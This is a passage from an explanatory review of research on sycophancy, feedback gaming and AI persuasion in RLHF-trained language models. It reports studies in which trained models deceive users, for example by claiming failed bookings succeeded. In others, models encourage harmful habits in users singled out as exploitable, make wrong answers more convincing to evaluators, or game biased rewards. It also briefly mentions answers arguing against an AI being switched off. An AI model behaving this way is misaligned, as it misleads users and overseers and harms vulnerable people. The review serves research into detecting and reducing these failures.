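Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in 60% of comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores agreement ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 points higher. If corrections score 0, then at strength 1 they have a weight of 1 and agreeing answers have a weight of 1.5. The average weight is 1.25 and the covariance between agreement and weight is 0.125, so agreement rises by 0.125/1.25 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%.

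| Strength of training | Weight of an agreeing answer | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 98% |

At strength 1, the model's answers split the same way as the raters' judgments. At strength 5, its answers agree with the false belief far more consistently than the raters do, although the raters have not changed.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. A model that never agreed gives training nothing to amplify, and Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident in its knowledge is largely protected. But strong training can undo this protection. With the same reward gap, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at strength 5 and 37% at strength 10.

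When training is weak, there is a simpler test. If $p$ is the original rate of agreement, the change is approximately

$$k \, p(1-p) \times (\text{average reward for agreeing} - \text{average reward for correcting})$$

At strength 0.1, the example gives 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.405, or about 1 percentage point. A developer can therefore predict the direction of a small change by comparing two average rewards.

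This comparison can mislead when training is strong, because the weights $e^{kr}$ magnify rare high scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 5. Agreeing answers average 0.5, so very weak training slightly reduces agreement, but training at strength 1 raises it from 50% to 85%. The paper's own example shows the opposite effect, where corrections eventually prevail as training gets stronger because a few of them are excellent.

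Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing $N$ answers from the original model and giving the user the highest-scoring one. This method, known as best-of-N, changes agreement by $N \, \mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny but consistent advantage can have a large effect. If the model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, the best of four answers will agree 94% of the time.

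### Which errors make the reward favour agreement

Raters' bias enters the reward through comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. Shapira and colleagues measure it by taking the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each such pair, and averaging over the pairs:

$$B = E\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer chosen})}{P(\text{correction chosen})}\right]$$

If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly, $B$ equals the gap in average reward. In the 60% example, $B$ is 0.405.

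A reward can favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters choose nine in ten of the agreeing answers 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that they choose it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds average 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction, the opposite of what a developer who only counted wins would predict.

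If real choices don't fit the formula, a positive $B$ can go with a reward that favours correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can't happen if $B$ is large compared with the error in the fit. For example, suppose the raters' choice rates and the fitted ones all lie between 10% and 90%, and differ by 2 percentage points on average. The reward gap is then at most 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.22 below $B$, so a $B$ of 0.405 still guarantees that the reward favours agreement. With an average error of 4 points, there would be no guarantee.

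The mathematical results don't explain why raters favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) found in existing preference data that people are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. Raters may find such responses kinder, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, as when users give a thumbs up or down. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that training can amplify, in much the same way, errors caused by shifts in a rater's own state.

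### Tests of the predictions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above accuracy, using questions from factual tests such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They added either a suggested answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer ("Are you sure?"). For each request, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of requests, the answers meant to support the user scored higher on average. The share was similar across model sizes.

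They then tested whether these scores predicted behaviour, using best-of-$N$ sampling on a version of Llama 3 without preference training. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on requests where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the same model trained by RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

The direction of these effects is better established than the 30–40% figure. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and the reward models may have been scoring that tone. Some of the requests also fit the definition poorly, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief.

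*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that much sycophancy is present before preference training begins. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models' scores before that stage were at least 92% of their scores after it. This is compatible with the theorems, which allow preference training to raise or lower sycophancy, but it limits how much of the sycophancy in these models raters' bias can explain. The researchers attribute more of it to the text and example answers that developers use in earlier stages.

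Sycophancy can also benefit a company when nobody rewards agreement, so removing raters' preference for agreement would not remove every incentive for it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on a user's topic as its advertising suggests. Suppose the user expects 20 and the AI's best estimate is 30. A more reliable AI would depart further from users' expectations on average, so if users check all answers equally often, the company does best with an AI that exaggerates and says, for example, 34. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the company does best with an AI that moves some answers towards what users expect and says, for example, 26. No pattern of checking in this model makes complete honesty the company's best policy.

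### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible. Of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the original did, they pick the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can get it by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

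$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{k} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

$m_1$ is the average weight $e^{kr}$ of agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of corrections. In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.405 at every strength of training, and it brings agreement back to 50%. In the example with rare charming answers, the penalty is 1.76 at strength 1, even though agreeing answers score lower on average.

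The penalty lowers the average reward, from 0.36 to 0.20 in the 60% example at strength 5. This loses nothing of value if the extra reward came only from bias, but if raters also chose agreeing answers because they were clearer, the penalty would cancel that advantage too. Setting a separate penalty for each request would be impractical at scale. A single penalty for all requests guarantees only that sycophancy doesn't rise on average, so it could still rise on some topics.

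The penalty also doesn't reduce sycophancy that was present before preference training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure 60.5% of the time before preference training and 63.8% afterwards, so undoing the increase would still leave the rate at 60.5%.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, based on a simple detector for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. It reduced sycophantic behaviour in several open models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports a related method for AI feedback. An AI judge followed Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model fitted to its choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. Penalising sycophancy instead made models less sensitive to users'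 stated opinions. To keep out similar biases, a developer could bar positive weights for any undesirable behaviour.

All these methods require someone to decide which agreement is bad. The detector in the penalty measures only whether an answer agrees with the user, so the developer must separately identify the requests that contain a false belief. If the developer penalised all agreement by 0.405, and raters also favoured the agreeing answer by 60% to 40% when the user was right, training would no longer make the model more likely to confirm a true belief.

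Experiments have found a similar drawback. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models that had answered a question wrongly by having a simulated user hesitantly give the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4–46.7% of these corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that yielding to pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of a model, which helps explain why reducing one often reduces the other.

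### Raters whose wants change

The penalty would not apply to Alice after she has been soothed, because she knows the facts about her diet and an assistant that agrees with her isn't endorsing a false belief. To extend the penalty to her case, a developer would have to decide that her new indifference was a mistake, which no test of factual accuracy can establish.

Lang and colleagues assume a single rater whose values never change and whose mood doesn't affect the ratings. If Alice rated honest warnings highly in January and soothing replies highly in December, anyone using their method would have to explain both sets of ratings with one set of values. They might mistake the difference for noise or for a change in what she believed about the assistant's work. Lang and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Kausik and colleagues in which choices depend on a hidden, changing state similar to an emotion.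 Such a model can represent the change in Alice, but a developer would still have to choose which state's ratings to follow.

Shapira and colleagues likewise take the rate at which raters choose each answer as given, but the trained model may affect the next round of ratings. Suppose people who have grown used to a model that agrees with them come to choose the agreeing answer in 70% of comparisons instead of 60%. The reward gap rises from 0.405 to 0.847, and training the original model at strength 5 now produces 99% agreement instead of 88%. The theorem gives the correct result for each round, but it doesn't cover how the first model changed the raters. The extra ten points are clearly error if the question is whether muscle turns into fat, but they might be error, manipulation or a real change of mind if the question is how much to worry about one's diet. The formula would give 99% in every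 case.

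## Training experiments on whether models learn to exploit feedback

The theory of biased ratings describes the model that ideal training would produce, but real training is less thorough. A model can learn only from replies it produces, and after safety training it may never produce the manipulative reply that would earn the highest rating.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to write more replies like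 the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones, then repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble, with about 128,000 opening situations in all. The model gave only one or two replies in each conversation.

| Setting | What earned a high rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit that the user wanted to continue | Encourage drinking, theft or violence |
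| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which the user couldn't see | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Getting an undecided user to try something harmful, which the simulated user then enjoyed | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

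Such replies appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model found them only through random variation in its own answers. The researchers saw the same pattern in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A different training method took longer but gave similar results, which suggests the cause was the feedback and not a quirk of one algorithm.

The settings test different weaknesses in feedback. The booking user would disapprove if they learned the truth, so this is deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it. The therapy user sees the whole reply and likes it. The political setting shows less about where sycophancy comes from, because the model already agreed with users often before this training. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies conflict on its origin. One found sycophancy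 in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later test of OpenAI's models at that stage did not reproduce the finding.

Williams and colleagues accept that some details are unrealistic. For example, their booking tool always fails, and harmful choices in the advice setting reliably lead to good experiences. They wanted to show that training on approval can produce this behaviour in plausible situations, and they do not estimate how often it would happen.

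### How the model singled out exploitable users

Many people in therapy would rate an uncomfortable truth higher than encouragement to keep drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Exploitable users approved of encouragement to continue a harmful habit, while the others disapproved. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

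Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the percentage was even lower.

A small minority of exploitable users can be enough for a model to learn to exploit them, if it can tell them apart from other users. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 3. A model that can't tell users apart and encourages everyone gains an average of 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points per conversation from exploitable users and loses 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 from the others, so it does better to encourage nobody. A model that can tell them apart can encourage only the exploitable users, gaining 3 points with each and losing nothing elsewhere, however rare those users are.

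The model learned the harmful behaviour faster when the notes gave users' favourite colour instead of describing their character. In these follow-up runs, half the users were exploitable, and the notes differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" in the earlier notes may have made the model more careful at first.

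In another run, both kinds of user began with identical messages and notes, so the model could distinguish them only by how they reacted during the conversation. It made many mistakes in telling them apart, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Hiding personal details from a model may therefore make its targeting less accurate without protecting everyone.

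*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines a related risk in models trained on the satisfaction of a mixed population of simulated users. It separates how readily a model endorses users' conduct from how well the model identifies which users are at fault. A model could keep that ability yet endorse users more often, whether or not they are at fault. The study also cites a theoretical result that when users' types are hidden, learning from preferences optimises for an average over the types. Exploitable users could then affect the answers everyone else gets.

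Targeting is hard to notice in ordinary checks. If 2% of users are exploitable, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the model trained with 2% showed no difference. These tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. A developer would have to examine conversations like those used in training to find the problem, and outsiders usually can't obtain them.

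The researchers also let a model trained with 10% exploitable users write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. In rare cases the reasoning was openly harmful. An influencer who sincerely believes such a justification is not manipulating the user by Noggle's definition. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its reply, so it is weak evidence for or against an intention to manipulate.

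### Safety training and AI judges as remedies

Developers would not normally train on approval alone. Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two public safety datasets into every round, making up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful replies in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the model was safer than it was.

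They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour.
- The judge received a written set of principles.
- The judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anything above 2.
- The researchers used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid, instead of discarding them.

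Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover that a confirmation was false, but might never find out that the model raised doubts about the weather after a software error.

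In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to recognise subtle harm. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the judge had allowed. This probably happened because users rated the most indulgent of the permitted replies highest. Each round of training could then make the model slightly more indulgent, even if no single example was harmful enough to remove.

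AI judges can also be swayed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which language models were more likely to give in to a challenge when it included detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion was wrong. The models also gave in more often when the challenge came as a reply in conversation than when they saw both positions side by side. A judge that compares answers side by side may be harder to sway than one that takes part in the conversation, but the comparison would not help it notice a failure that neither answer mentions.

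### People checking answers against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training made wrong answers more convincing to real people. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were right.

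The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters in three ways. Two were for the questions. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of this kind of argument, and the other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The third was for programs, where the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

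Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, and were paid more for correct judgments. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against the story. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
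|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the increase. With the specialised reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

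Evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One evaluator was certain that a faulty program was correct because it passed all four tests the evaluator had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

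As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the same 250 problems for each task. Correctness rose, while acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the problem. On the question-answering task, however, the control reward depended only on which answer the model chose, not on its argument. The control model's arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators frequently said they were unsure.

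### The failed replication

*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) began as an attempt to build on Wen and colleagues' work. Carroll had also helped lead the experiments with simulated users. When the three researchers reran the question task with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

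The reason was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, although the stories averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer. It judged 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story, so it had no direct way to check whether the argument was true. Because the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, persuasive writing was the main way to earn more reward.

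Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. They also revised the reward model's instructions so that it would discount quotations that didn't match the story. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

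Chandna and colleagues also kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the revised instructions must also have mattered. The researchers did not test those two changes separately. They attribute the original pattern in the simulated results entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

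They found smaller flaws in the programming task. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun this task with the flaws fixed, but would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They said they had neither instructed the models to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They added that shortening text is common where computing power is limited, and that smaller companies may do it too. They still claim the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

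Their reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. Real raters skim long documents, but a developer would rarely ask a model to answer questions about a story while withholding most of it. The comparison with hurried raters is also imperfect, because the evaluators in the study could consult the story. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper did not mention these restrictions, and that judges in the earlier research it drew on had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations.

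Neither side has repeated the human study with the corrected setup, so we don't know whether the improved model's remaining wrong answers would also be more persuasive. Even if they were, people might be better off overall. Suppose acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did with the general reward model. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%.

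The original human results still show that training on a reward with little connection to the truth can make wrong answers more convincing to real people. They don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the increase from 41.0% to 65.1% is not an estimate for other systems. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they consider the danger better established for users' ratings than for paid raters' ratings. One reason, according to Williams and colleagues, is that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

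### Honest ratings that teach the wrong objective

Feedback can also mislead training when nobody has flattered or deceived the raters. Hahm and colleagues showed this with the model whose good answers repeated the word "AI". They built it deliberately from the open model Qwen2.5-7B. For requests containing "can you", they trained it to give both helpful answers that used "AI" and harmful or unhelpful answers that didn't.

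GPT-4.1 acted as the rater. For each of 5,120 requests, it ranked four answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers used the best and worst as a training pair. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. This gap did not reflect a preference for the word itself, because when two answers had otherwise similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79.4% of the time.

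Before preference training, 19.4% of the model's answers contained the word. Afterwards 100% did, whether the researchers used a separate reward model or trained directly on the choices. Only about a fifth of the requests in this dataset contained "can you", so the model was now using the word far beyond the requests that first prompted it. The answers also improved by GPT-4.1's standards, which would make the training look like a success.

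To check whether people would choose similarly, the researchers asked 20 participants to pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 requests each. In 36.05% of the 993 usable cases, the answer picked as best contained the word and the one picked as worst did not. The reverse was true in 1.31%. This supports using GPT-4.1 as a substitute for people on this point, but the researchers did not train a model on the participants' choices.

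Because these honest choices don't record why an answer won, several objectives can fit them equally well. Suppose every good answer contains the word and every poor answer lacks it. One reward model gives 3 points for quality and nothing for the word, a second gives 1.5 points for each, and a third gives 3 points for the word alone. All three score good answers 3 points above poor ones and predict that people will choose the good answer about 95% of the time. More ratings of the same kind can't show which model is right. Their scores differ only for answers that have one feature without the other, such as a good answer without the word, which they would score 3, 1.5 and 0 respectively.

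The real data contained some other pairs, and the trained reward model seems to have learned to reward both features. Given pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one containing "AI" higher 76.9% of the time.

A reward model that rewards only quality can still promote the word "AI" if good answers tend to contain it. Hahm and colleagues built a model whose good answers usually contained the word. They then used each of four public reward models to choose the best of several answers from it. In matched pairs, these reward models preferred answers without the word. Yet the more answers there were to choose from, the more often the winner contained it. A developer could test such a reward model, correctly find no bias toward the word, and still end up with a biased system.

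The control that equalised answer quality supports this explanation. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, choosing the best of 16 did not increase its use. When answers with the word were only slightly better, its use rose from 11.0% to 33.2%. The researchers also trained two ordinary models with reward models fitted to the biased choices. Use of the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Biased data can therefore affect a model that didn't produce it, but the effect was much weaker.

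The word "AI" is harmless, but when the researchers repeated the selection test with nine other habits, picking the highest-scoring answers made all nine more common. These habits included promoting Nike or Tesla, claiming that women are superior to men, and arguing that the AI should not be switched off.

The attempted remedies reduced the bias but also removed much of the improvement in quality. The table shows results for three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to ignore irrelevant features. The last column is the trained model's average score in comparisons with the original, counting a tie as half a win.

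| Reward model | Method | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Score against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages several reward models | 100% | Above 0.90 |
| RRM | Adds comparisons with answers to other requests | 67% | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | Limits the information the reward model keeps about an answer | 59% | 0.64 |

Collecting new comparisons after each round of training also helped only slowly. By the fifth round, both answers in 64.5% of the accumulated pairs contained the word, so comparisons within those pairs no longer rewarded it. Training then increased the word's use much less, but quality also improved more slowly. The researchers tried to detect the problem by finding requests where the model's answers fell into two groups with different rewards. More than half of the requests this method flagged were false alarms.

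Hahm and colleagues created the link between the word and quality themselves, so it remains unclear whether the problem arises in ordinary training. A similar link could form by accident if, for instance, most of the careful answers in a dataset came from writers with the same political views. To check for this, a developer would need to test the reward model on answers that separate quality from the suspected bias, and then examine the trained system's own answers.

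### Simulated users, real evaluators and deliberately built models

Simulated users let researchers run many rounds of rating and retraining on subjects such as drug use and violence, where a trial with real users could hurt someone. But the researchers also decide what the simulated users reward, so the therapy experiment doesn't show that 2% of real users, or any other share, approve of harmful replies. It does show that training can teach a model to target such users if something reveals who they are.

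Only the study by Wen and colleagues measured whether training changed how well people could judge a model's answers. The measurement took 150 hours of human work for two narrow tasks. The evaluators saw the answers only after training ended, so their mistakes did not affect it. None of these three experiments repeatedly trained a model on the reactions of real people, which is what a company does when it keeps retraining its assistant on users' ratings.

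Deliberately built models are best for isolating a cause. Hahm and colleagues equalised quality and saw the bias stop growing, a test that would be much harder to run in a commercial system with thousands of overlapping influences. But methods that catch a deliberately created fault may miss one that develops during training. In earlier work, a detector that reads a model's internal activity scored 99.3% at spotting faulty code from a model trained to sabotage programs, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tested a similar detector on the model from their own programming task, and it did little better than guessing.

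In all three experiments, the standard for judging answers stayed the same. Williams and colleagues call the behavior they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to what people want. They also trained models on conversations of up to ten steps, where formal models suggest that changing people might earn more reward. Training became unstable, and the resulting models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. The simulated users could be pleased or fooled, but their instructions fixed what they would approve of, so these experiments can't show whether an assistant could change what someone like Alice wants.

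## Experiments on how AI influence changes what people believe, want and approve

Unlike the simulated users in those training experiments, real people can change what they want, and they do so even when no AI is trying to influence them. An experiment on influence therefore needs to establish whether the AI caused a change, and whether it did so by giving people good reasons or by exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. Random assignment can show whether the AI caused the change. To find out how, researchers also need to do something else, for example check whether what the AI told people was true, or let people reconsider once they know how it influenced them.

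### How much people change their answers anyway

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including time on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks, and no AI tried to persuade them. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered to make them harder to recognise.

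The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved harder trade-offs. Someone who does so 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). If that person talked to an AI in between, a researcher without a comparison group might blame the AI for a change that would have happened anyway.

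Random wavering mostly cancels out in a group's average, because some people switch towards an option while others switch away from it. But it inflates counts of how many people changed their minds. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), 30.1% of participants who reflected on a policy with an AI's help changed their rating of it, but so did 17.4% of the control group. The AI-guided exercise can therefore account for only about 13 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that such a shift could come from constructive reflection or from steering.

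Some of the change in the kidney study was probably more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. The researchers argue that an AI should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but they found that people's choices alone reveal little about why those choices changed. Two weeks is also a short baseline, since over a year Alice might have lost interest in her diet without any influence from her assistant.

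### Approval: sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's conduct or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with an AI that the researchers had set up to be either critical or sycophantic. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

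The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the critical ones. The first two rows give differences in points on seven-point scales, with the percentage difference in brackets.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
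| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | About 9% higher | About 15% higher | About 9% higher |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

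The influence was about as strong whether the reply was warm or machine-like. Participants trusted replies less when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written them, but the replies influenced them about as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result.

Even a 9% difference in ratings could lead training to produce a highly sycophantic model. In the live chats, the difference was 0.46 points on the seven-point scale, and the study's margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen sycophantic conversation would outscore a randomly chosen critical one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60% preference for agreement that, in the earlier calculation, strong training turned into agreement 88% or 98% of the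 time. The comparison is rough, because each participant rated only one AI, while raters in training usually choose between two answers.

The sycophantic replies got higher ratings but made participants less willing to apologise, so a developer who trained on those ratings would reward replies that make users less willing to apologise. Asking users to rate fairness instead might not help, because participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

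These experiments show that the AI's stance caused the differences, but they can't cleanly separate learning from manipulation. Cheng and colleagues gave every participant either endorsement or criticism, leaving out a neutral reply because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we don't know how much of the difference came from the sycophantic AI persuading people that they were right, and how much from the critical one persuading them that they were wrong. The forum's verdict provides an outside standard for the imagined conflicts, though only from one online community. The real conflicts had no such standard because nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been too hard on themselves and learned something true from the reassurance. The best evidence against the sycophantic replies is that they mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and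 so left out reasons that participants needed to judge their own conduct.

### Belief: political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on belief, which covered 707 political issues. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a political statement twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between the ratings, most of them talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

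Across the conditions the researchers tested, the AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI can be more persuasive than expert humans.

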